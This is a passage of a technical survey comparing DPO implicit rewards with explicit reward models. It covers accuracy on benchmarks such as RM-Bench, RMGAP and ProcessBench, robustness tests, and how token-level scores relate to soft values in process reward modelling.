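The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3 per cent of the time and the explicit model 98.0 per cent. When the policy wrote one route for each training and test network, none was valid.

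This result rules out the policy's need to generate answers as a general explanation for poor ranking. It also shows that a policy can score answers accurately even if it is useless at the task itself.

### Results from other models

Several earlier and later studies also found this gap, though its size varies. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward on three preference datasets, starting from three models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit model did better in 52 per cent of comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model did better in over 90 per cent of comparisons. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3 per cent on average and by 7 per cent at most. It also did worse when only the prompts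 changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the model writing the answers changed.

Lin and colleagues found no gap on familiar data, but the later chat experiment by Razin and colleagues found one of 10.6 points. The amount of training may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues trained for one or two epochs, while Razin and colleagues trained for five epochs on only 2,000 pairs, until both models ranked more than 99 per cent of the pairs correctly. The implicit reward in the later experiment therefore had more chance to memorize particular words.

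*RM-Bench* (2024) provides opposing evidence. It pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and compares released DPO models with explicit reward models trained on the same four datasets. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Score | HH-RLHF | StackExchange | Nectar | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, with the reference | 62.1 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Explicit reward model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 54.1 | 52.2 |
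| DPO policy's probability alone | 54.4 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward ranked first on every dataset. It may work well on wrong answers that closely resemble correct ones for the same reason it works well on the code pairs. The policy's probability is a useful baseline because, as the last row shows, two of the four scores fell below chance without the reference used in training.

Explicit models again do better on a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). To build it, Zhou and Li had language models write four answers to a question in different styles, then write prompts that each answer would fit best. A prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, or for an explanation that teenagers will follow. Every answer is right for some prompts and wrong for others, so any score that ignores the prompt, such as one based on length, gets exactly 50 per cent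 of pairs right, apart from ties. The "best of four" column gives the share of prompts for which the score ranks the right answer first.

| Score | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 25 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, explicit | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, explicit | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, probability alone | 61.3 | 37.2 |

The two Tülu models are the fairest comparison because they share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They are still separate releases, so differences in their training could account for part of the 7-point gap. Skywork has a different base model, Qwen3 8B, and different training data, so its lead over the DPO model shows little about implicit rewards.

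Zhou and Li also rephrased each request twice and checked whether the ranking of the four answers stayed the same. It stayed the same more often with the explicit Tülu model than with the DPO one. Consistency alone proves little, since a score that didn't depend on the prompt at all would be perfectly consistent. The DPO score's accuracy near 50 per cent suggests that it depends only weakly on what the user asked for.

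The score in the last row uses no preference pairs. It is the sum of an instruction-tuned model's log-probabilities, with most of the weight on the first few dozen tokens. It beat the DPO score by 6 points, again with a different base model. The task may favour this score, because an answer that suits a prompt is usually more probable after that prompt. A DPO model's reference also gives such answers a higher probability, so dividing by the reference removes this advantage. Ranking the same pairs by the Tülu policy's own probabilities, and by its reference's, would separate this effect from the choice of base model.

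Some current tests change the score. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) measures accuracy on UltraFeedback and on two datasets that its models were not trained on, but divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. This can reverse a ranking, because a log-ratio of 12 over 200 tokens is higher in total than 10 over 100 tokens but lower per token. Accuracy measured with the divided score therefore doesn't show how accurate the undivided score is. The paper also finds that two DPO variants designed to keep the preferred answers probable lose more accuracy than the other methods.

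### Separating content from presentation

The average accuracies above can hide a preference for long or heavily formatted answers. *RM-Bench* tests for this preference using three versions of each correct and each wrong answer (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), and compares every correct version with every wrong one. In "easy" comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In "normal" ones, both answers have the same style, and in "hard" ones, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Always choosing the longer answer would score close to 100 per cent on the easy comparisons and close to zero on the hard ones.

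Tulu 2 13B, a DPO model, scored 86.9 per cent on the easy comparisons, 66.7 on the normal and 37.7 on the hard. SOLAR 10.7B, another DPO model, scored 57.5, 67.6 and 69.4. A model that judged only content would score about the same on all three, so SOLAR's rising scores suggest that it did well on the hard comparisons partly because it preferred plainer answers. Like Tulu, explicit reward models had the more usual bias toward elaborate answers. The best of them overall scored 89.0, 74.7 and 46.6.

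Accuracy also misses changes that shrink a margin without reversing the ranking. If a paraphrase reduces a margin from 3 to 0.1, the pair still counts as correct, although the predicted share of people who prefer the better answer drops from 95 to 52 per cent. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) test for such losses in *Reward Auditor*. For each pair, they compute the predicted share before and after a change, such as replacing words with synonyms, translating the answers or adding typos to the prompt. They divide the average loss by the standard deviation of the losses to get an effect size. To see whether chance could explain the result, they randomly flip the signs of the individual losses many times and count how often this produces an equally strong effect. They also correct for running ten such tests on each model.

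On the chat pairs from *RM-Bench*, translation significantly reduced the confidence of 18 of the 21 explicit reward models. Of the two DPO models, SOLAR lost confidence when answers became longer (effect size 0.77) or gained formatting (0.91), and to a lesser extent after translation (0.46) and synonym changes (0.27). None of the ten changes significantly reduced the confidence of the other, Tulu 2. Explicit rewards are evidently sensitive to wording too, and sensitivity varies so much between models that each model's score needs its own test.

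The results also depend on the scale of the score. Without beta, log-ratios added up over hundreds of tokens push most predicted shares close to 0 or 100 per cent, where even a large change in the margin barely changes the share. The test should therefore use the beta from training.

### Whose judgement the labels record

All these accuracies measure agreement with a benchmark's labels, which are themselves judgements. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, so 75 per cent accuracy means agreeing with GPT-4 75 per cent of the time. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, language models wrote the prompts and answers and judged how well they matched. The researchers inspected a random 20 per cent by hand. Mathematics benchmarks can check correctness, but that is only part of what a reader wants from an explanation.

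To test a score against the intended preference, a developer has to ask the people concerned to compare answers of the kind the score will be used on. Several judgements per pair are worth collecting because they show the highest accuracy a score could reach. If 73 per cent of people prefer one answer in every pair, a perfect score, which always favours the majority's answer, matches a single randomly chosen judge only 73 per cent of the time. Two judges would agree with each other 61 per cent of the time, so a score can agree with people more often than they agree among themselves.

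With several judgements per pair, the developer can also check the size of the margins, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure. Judgements on pairs with a margin near 1 should split about 73 to 27. If they split 58 to 42, the score may still rank answers well, but its margins are too large for how much people agree.

A paraphrase test can reveal errors in the score without any new labels. If people would make the same choice in either wording but the score reverses its ranking, the score is wrong in at least one version. A pass is weaker evidence, since a score can rank consistently by the wrong criterion. Paraphrases may also differ in clarity or tone, so people should judge a sample of the reworded pairs.

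### Using the score as a training target

A score that ranks a fixed set of answers well may still be a poor target for further training, because training searches for answers that the score rates unusually highly. Even choosing the best of a few candidates is harder than ranking two. Skywork's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on pairs to 49 per cent when the task was to pick one answer out of four.

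Lamparth and colleagues note that a DPO policy is already the optimum of its own implicit reward under the KL penalty, so training it further on that reward with the same reference and beta would bring no improvement. A smaller beta would only exaggerate what the policy had already learned. The implicit reward can still be useful for labeling new answers for another model, or when a developer combines it with other evidence.

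Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO, then ran two more rounds on new answers labelled by either an explicit reward model or the DPO model's implicit reward. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1 to 13.9 per cent with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward's. They tested only one small model, but the explicit model was also more accurate on unfamiliar data.

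The spread of the scores also matters. Razin and colleagues divided the typical gap between two answers to the same prompt by the standard deviation of all the scores. On chat pairs, this ratio was 1.01 for the explicit model and 0.81 for the implicit reward. A lower ratio means that more of the variation is between prompts, which doesn't help to choose between answers to the same prompt. Some of the same researchers had earlier proved that reinforcement learning slows down when the rewards for different answers to a prompt are close together. Two scores with equal accuracy can therefore train a policy at different speeds.

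A reward model's benchmark accuracy only loosely predicts how well a policy trained on it performs. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, *RM-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.55 between the two for its own benchmark and 0.21 for the older *RewardBench*. Both figures come from four explicit reward models, and neither is statistically significant.

Zang and colleagues report a much stronger relationship for loss of confidence. They trained two policies with each of ten reward models, one on clean data and one on altered prompts and answers. The more confidence a reward model lost in their test, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. They had picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, which tends to strengthen a correlation, and trained the policies on the same chat data they had used for the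 test. The comparison also measures how well each policy withstood the alterations, and a reward model that is equally wrong on clean and altered data would pass it. A developer who plans to optimize against an implicit reward still needs a short trial run, like the one Lamparth and colleagues recommend for corrected scores, with people judging the resulting answers.

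## Reading the reward token by token

A single score for an answer doesn't show which part of the answer earned it. The implicit reward appears to offer that detail, because it is a sum with one term per token:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Researchers often read each term as credit for its token, or the sum of the terms in a reasoning step as credit for that step. Under an ideal fit, each term has an exact meaning, but it reflects how the answer was likely to continue as much as the token itself.

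### The change in a soft value

Take a partial answer, let the reference complete it many times, and average $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the completions. Beta times the log of that average is the soft value of the partial answer:

$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

A finished answer has nothing left to complete, so its soft value equals its reward. Before the first token, the soft value equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, the prompt constant.

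The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Adding this up over every answer that starts with a given prefix shows that the policy multiplies the prefix's probability by $\exp(V/\beta)/Z(x)$. Dividing the result for one prefix by the result for the prefix one token shorter gives the token's score:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=V(x,y_{\le t})-V(x,y_{<t}).$$

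*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general version in which each token can have its own reward. A token's log-ratio is then its reward plus the change in soft value.

In an example with two-token answers and beta equal to 1, the reference model starts with a or b equally often. Half of its completions after a are correct and get a reward of 1. The other half, and all completions after b, get 0. The soft value is 0.36 at the start, 0.62 after a and 0 after b.

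| First token | Its score | Second token | Its score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.26 | Right | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| a | 0.26 | Wrong | −0.62 | −0.36 |
| b | −0.36 | Either | 0 | −0.36 |

The right answer's total is 1 higher than the others because its reward is 1 higher. How that total splits between its two tokens depends on how often the reference finishes correctly after *a*. The right second token would score only 0.07 if the reference did so nine times in ten, but 0.84 if it did so one time in ten. Likewise, *b* could be the first line of a valid proof by a method that the reference always gets wrong, and *a* could contain a mistake that the reference often corrects.

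Beta also changes the split. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* shows that the soft value lies between the average and highest rewards of the completions, approaching the average as beta grows and the highest as beta shrinks. At a beta of 0.1, the soft value after a is 0.93, so a scores 0.07 and b scores −0.86. A token then gets almost no reward for keeping a good outcome possible, but a large penalty for ruling it out.

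We also can't tell from a token's score how judges would have divided the reward among the tokens. Suppose they gave 0.5 for the first token, a, then 0.5 for the right second token or −0.5 for the wrong one. The totals would still be 1 and 0, so the labels, the optimal policy and the token scores would stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues show that this holds for any way of dividing the reward that keeps the totals the same.

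### What labels on whole answers leave open

With every answer compared, the totals fix the token scores, because the probabilities at each position have to sum to one. Real data cover only a few paths. Suppose that the labels compare just one pair, the right answer beginning with a and one particular answer beginning with b, and set the margin at 1. These policies fit equally well:

| Policy | a | Right, after a | b | Second token, after b |
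|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.26 | 0.38 | −0.36 | 0 |
| All credit to the first token | 0.38 | 0 | −0.62 | 0 |
| All credit to the second token | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.62 |

Comparing the right and wrong endings of *a* would rule out the middle row, because those answers share their first token and can differ only in the second. Pairs that branch from a common prefix therefore give much more information about which tokens deserve credit than pairs of unrelated answers do.

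*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* proves that the sum of a model's token scores up to any point equals the soft value of the model's own implicit reward. The proof uses only the fact that probabilities sum to one, so the result holds for any two language models, even if neither was trained on preferences. It guarantees that the partial sums are consistent with the scores of complete answers, but not that those scores are correct, and most of those answers have no label.

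The early evidence that DPO assigns credit sensibly was a handful of examples. In one, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. A DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B gave the altered words low scores and scored the other words much as before. The researchers call this evidence qualitative, and it doesn't show how often the lowest score falls on an error.

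Rafailov and colleagues also tested the scores indirectly through beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once and extends the most probable. If the fit is ideal, searching for a probable answer under the policy is equivalent to searching for one with high reward, taking the KL penalty into account. Keeping five partial answers raised the win rate on summaries by 10 to 15 per cent. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which they attribute to over-optimizing the learned reward.

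### Step scores from final answers

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* trains what it calls an implicit process reward model. The training data are eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the paper fits the log-ratio with either DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions or a cross-entropy loss that treats $\sigma$ of the implicit reward as the probability that a single solution is right.

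To test the result, they had three models write up to 64 solutions to each of 500 problems, scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, and kept the one with the highest score. Averaged over models and numbers of candidates, the chosen solution was right 50.4 per cent of the time with DPO, 48.4 per cent with cross-entropy, and 47.8 per cent with their version of Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd labels each step by sampling completions from it and counting how many succeed, so it took about 39 times as much compute to develop as the cross-entropy model.

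Removing the reference hardly changed these results. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 64 candidates.

| Score used to choose | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| Untrained reference's probability | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 |
| DPO, reference in training and scoring | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
| DPO, reference in training only | 27.8 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
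| DPO, no reference | 25.6 | 58.2 | 74.0 |

With 500 problems, the standard error is about 2 points, so the last three rows are hard to tell apart. According to the paper, this reference already gives good steps a high probability, so dividing by it removes some of that signal. A developer who only ranks solutions can therefore do without the reference model. But the token scores can then no longer be read as changes in soft value, because leaving out the reference is equivalent to using a uniform one, which makes the soft value an average over random strings of tokens.

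Another result suggests that training ended far from an ideal fit. An ideal policy would solve more problems than its reference, because correct answers get more reward. After DPO, the model solved 25.8 per cent of the test problems by itself, down from 45.2 per cent. The scores still ranked solutions well, but we can't assume each token's score is the change in soft value that the theory describes.

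Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement, but the paper notes that those labels are noisy and that its way of using them may not be the best. Choosing among complete solutions is also an insensitive test of step-level scoring, because a score can rank the right solution first and still misplace the errors in the others.

### Finding the first error

ProcessBench tests step scores directly, using mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which a model finds that exact step, and the share of correct solutions in which it flags nothing. A model that never flags anything therefore scores zero.

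*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports an average F1 of 43.2 for the implicit process reward model trained with DPO and 42.8 for the one trained with cross-entropy. A model trained on labelled steps reached 78.3, but it was also nine times as large. The DPO model scored 72.1 on school problems and 26.7 on the hardest competition set, which is too low to rely on for finding errors.

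The partial sums are better at predicting which of two answers will win. Nikulkov trained several kinds of reward model on the same general preference data and measured their ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, first with whole answers and then with only the first half of each. His method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), trains an explicit reward model with added penalties that pull each token's score towards the next token's score and the final score.

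| Model | Explicit: whole | Explicit: half | Implicit: whole | Implicit: half | TCRM: whole | TCRM: half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 48.0 | 78.2 | 73.6 | 84.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 52.0 | 83.0 | 77.8 | 90.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 78.3 | 93.6 | 88.9 |

An ordinary explicit reward model is trained only on its score at the last token, so its score halfway through an answer is close to noise. The implicit reward adds up contributions from every token, and it reaches most of its accuracy by halfway through the answer. This doesn't prove that it detects good reasoning early, because the habits of the answer's source would also be visible in the first half.

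### Training on every prefix

Gao and colleagues, who blame the weakness on training that constrains only a finished answer's total, propose an implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM). It keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every token. For a prefix of $t$ tokens, the score is

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

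The loss pushes this score above a margin $m$ at every prefix of a solution that ended correctly, and below $-m$ at every prefix of one that ended incorrectly. It wrongly lowers the score of a good opening that led to a wrong answer, but over many solutions such an opening should also appear in correct ones. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench. Q-RM is an existing token-level reward model that Gao and colleagues class as explicit.

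| Starting model | DPO | Cross-entropy | IPVRM | Q-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

IPVRM's lead over DPO ranges from 3 to 11 points here. In choosing among complete solutions, its lead was less than 2 points for every starting model, averaged across two sets of problems. This difference fits the diagnosis, since labels on whole answers constrain the totals. The training solutions also contained tags such as ASSESS and VERIFY, which ProcessBench solutions lack, so part of the gain may come from handling the change of format better.

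Summing only the current step's token scores, instead of all scores up to that point, also raised F1 for Qwen3 0.6B, from 23.2 to 27.8 with DPO and from 32.1 to 39.1 with IPVRM. Giving early prefixes more weight in training raised IPVRM's F1 further, to 40.1, but made it worse at choosing complete solutions. Giving late prefixes more weight had the opposite effects.

Single-token scores remained uninformative. Gao and colleagues cut solutions at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens at each, and completed each of the 2,500 branches once. The correlation between a token's score and the success of its branch was 0.02, about the size of its standard error. A weak correlation was likely because one completion is a noisy measure of a token's value, but the result does not support reading a single token's score as its effect on the outcome.

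The scores can still help in training. Qwen3 0.6B averaged 14.5 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning with final-answer rewards alone. Adding DPO's token scores lowered the average to 14.0 per cent, and adding IPVRM's raised it to 16.3 per cent. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* found that scoring single tokens worked less well than scoring whole steps when training agents.

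### A likely failure and a wrong step

Even a perfectly accurate prefix value does not necessarily fall at an error. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as the probability that the final answer will be right, given the text so far. By this definition, a correct step can score badly if the remaining steps are difficult, and an error can score well if the model usually corrects it. Nikulkov gives the same warning about his own scores.

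*The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses an extra output layer to estimate the probability $p_t$ that each prefix of a solution contains a mistaken step. To learn from final answers alone, it combines these estimates into one for the whole solution, with weights proportional to $e^{p_t/\alpha}$. If three prefixes have estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the combined estimate is 0.90 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, compared with a plain average of 0.37. The prefix most likely to be wrong therefore dominates the loss. Taking the maximum instead failed because the model learned to evaluate only the complete solution and gave every earlier prefix the same trivial value.

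The paper reports better error detection than earlier methods trained on final answers. Its central assumption is that a solution with a correct final answer contains no wrong steps. A lucky guess or two errors that cancel would violate this assumption.

### Matching ratios for tokens and turns

*TokenRatio* models preferences between individual tokens. At each position, it treats the next token of the preferred answer as preferred to the next token of the rejected one, then applies the Bregman losses to that comparison. The two tokens follow different prefixes, so the constants that depend on the prefix no longer cancel. In the two-token example, the right token after a has a reward 1 higher than any ending of b, but its log-ratio is only 0.38 higher. The remaining 0.62 is the difference between the soft values of a and b. *TokenRatio* estimates such differences with a small added network,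 or replaces them with a difference between KL divergences.

Its ideal token scores also differ from DPO's, because they use the reference's plain average reward after each token instead of the soft value. In the example, a scores 0.22 and b scores −0.28. The total is −0.40 for a with the wrong ending and −0.28 for b, although both answers earn no reward. Answers with equal rewards therefore no longer get equal totals, which is a drawback for anyone who needs to score whole answers.

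Another problem is that the preference model multiplies the probabilities at each position to get the probability that one answer beats another, so the two answers' chances of winning can sum to less than 1. If the preferred answer has a 0.9 probability of winning at each of two positions, it wins overall with probability 0.81 and the rejected answer wins with probability 0.01, for a total of 0.82. The method still produced good policies. With Llama 3 8B, its two versions averaged 70.4 and 70.5 per cent on six general benchmarks, compared with 66.2 for DPO. None of these benchmarks tests whether the token scores identify errors.

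For agents that act over many turns, *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* raises each turn's ratio to a power $\omega_i$, so the log-ratio of the whole run becomes

$$\sum_i \omega_i\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{turn } i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{turn } i)}.$$

A turn gets the larger of two weights if the reference model's average probability per token on it falls below a threshold. This is meant to concentrate training on turns that the model has learned poorly, but the weight depends on the probability the reference assigns to the turn, whether or not the turn was a mistake. Weighting can reverse the sign of the summed log-ratios. If two turns have log-ratios of 2 and −1, the plain sum is 1, but with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 it is −0.5. The derivation assumes that the ideal policy chooses each preferred turn with a probability close to 1, which is implausible when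 several actions would do equally well.

### Checking scores against labelled steps

Step scores are safest for comparing partial answers to the same prompt, where the evidence is strongest. Before using them to locate errors, a developer needs to test them on labelled steps from the models whose answers will be scored, in the format those models use. People mark the first wrong step in each solution. The developer then picks a threshold on one part of the data and measures both ProcessBench accuracies on the rest, separately for easy and hard problems. With 200 flawed solutions, the standard error is up to 3.5 percentage points. The score should clearly beat simple rules, such as flagging the longest step or the step with the lowest probability under the reference model.

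A developer can check more directly whether the score responds to errors by making two copies of each of a few hundred correct solutions. The developer inserts one error into the first copy, as Rafailov and colleagues did with the salary, and makes a harmless change of wording at the same place in the second. If the score falls about as much for the rewording as for the error, it is responding to unfamiliar text.

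When the score and the human labels differ, sampling can show why. Suppose a step that people consider correct gets a low score. The developer has the reference model complete the solution 100 times from just before the step and 100 times from just after it. If the success rate drops from 60 to 20 per cent, the low score correctly predicts that the reference model does worse after the step. If the success rate doesn't change, the score is wrong about both the step's correctness and its effect on the model's success.
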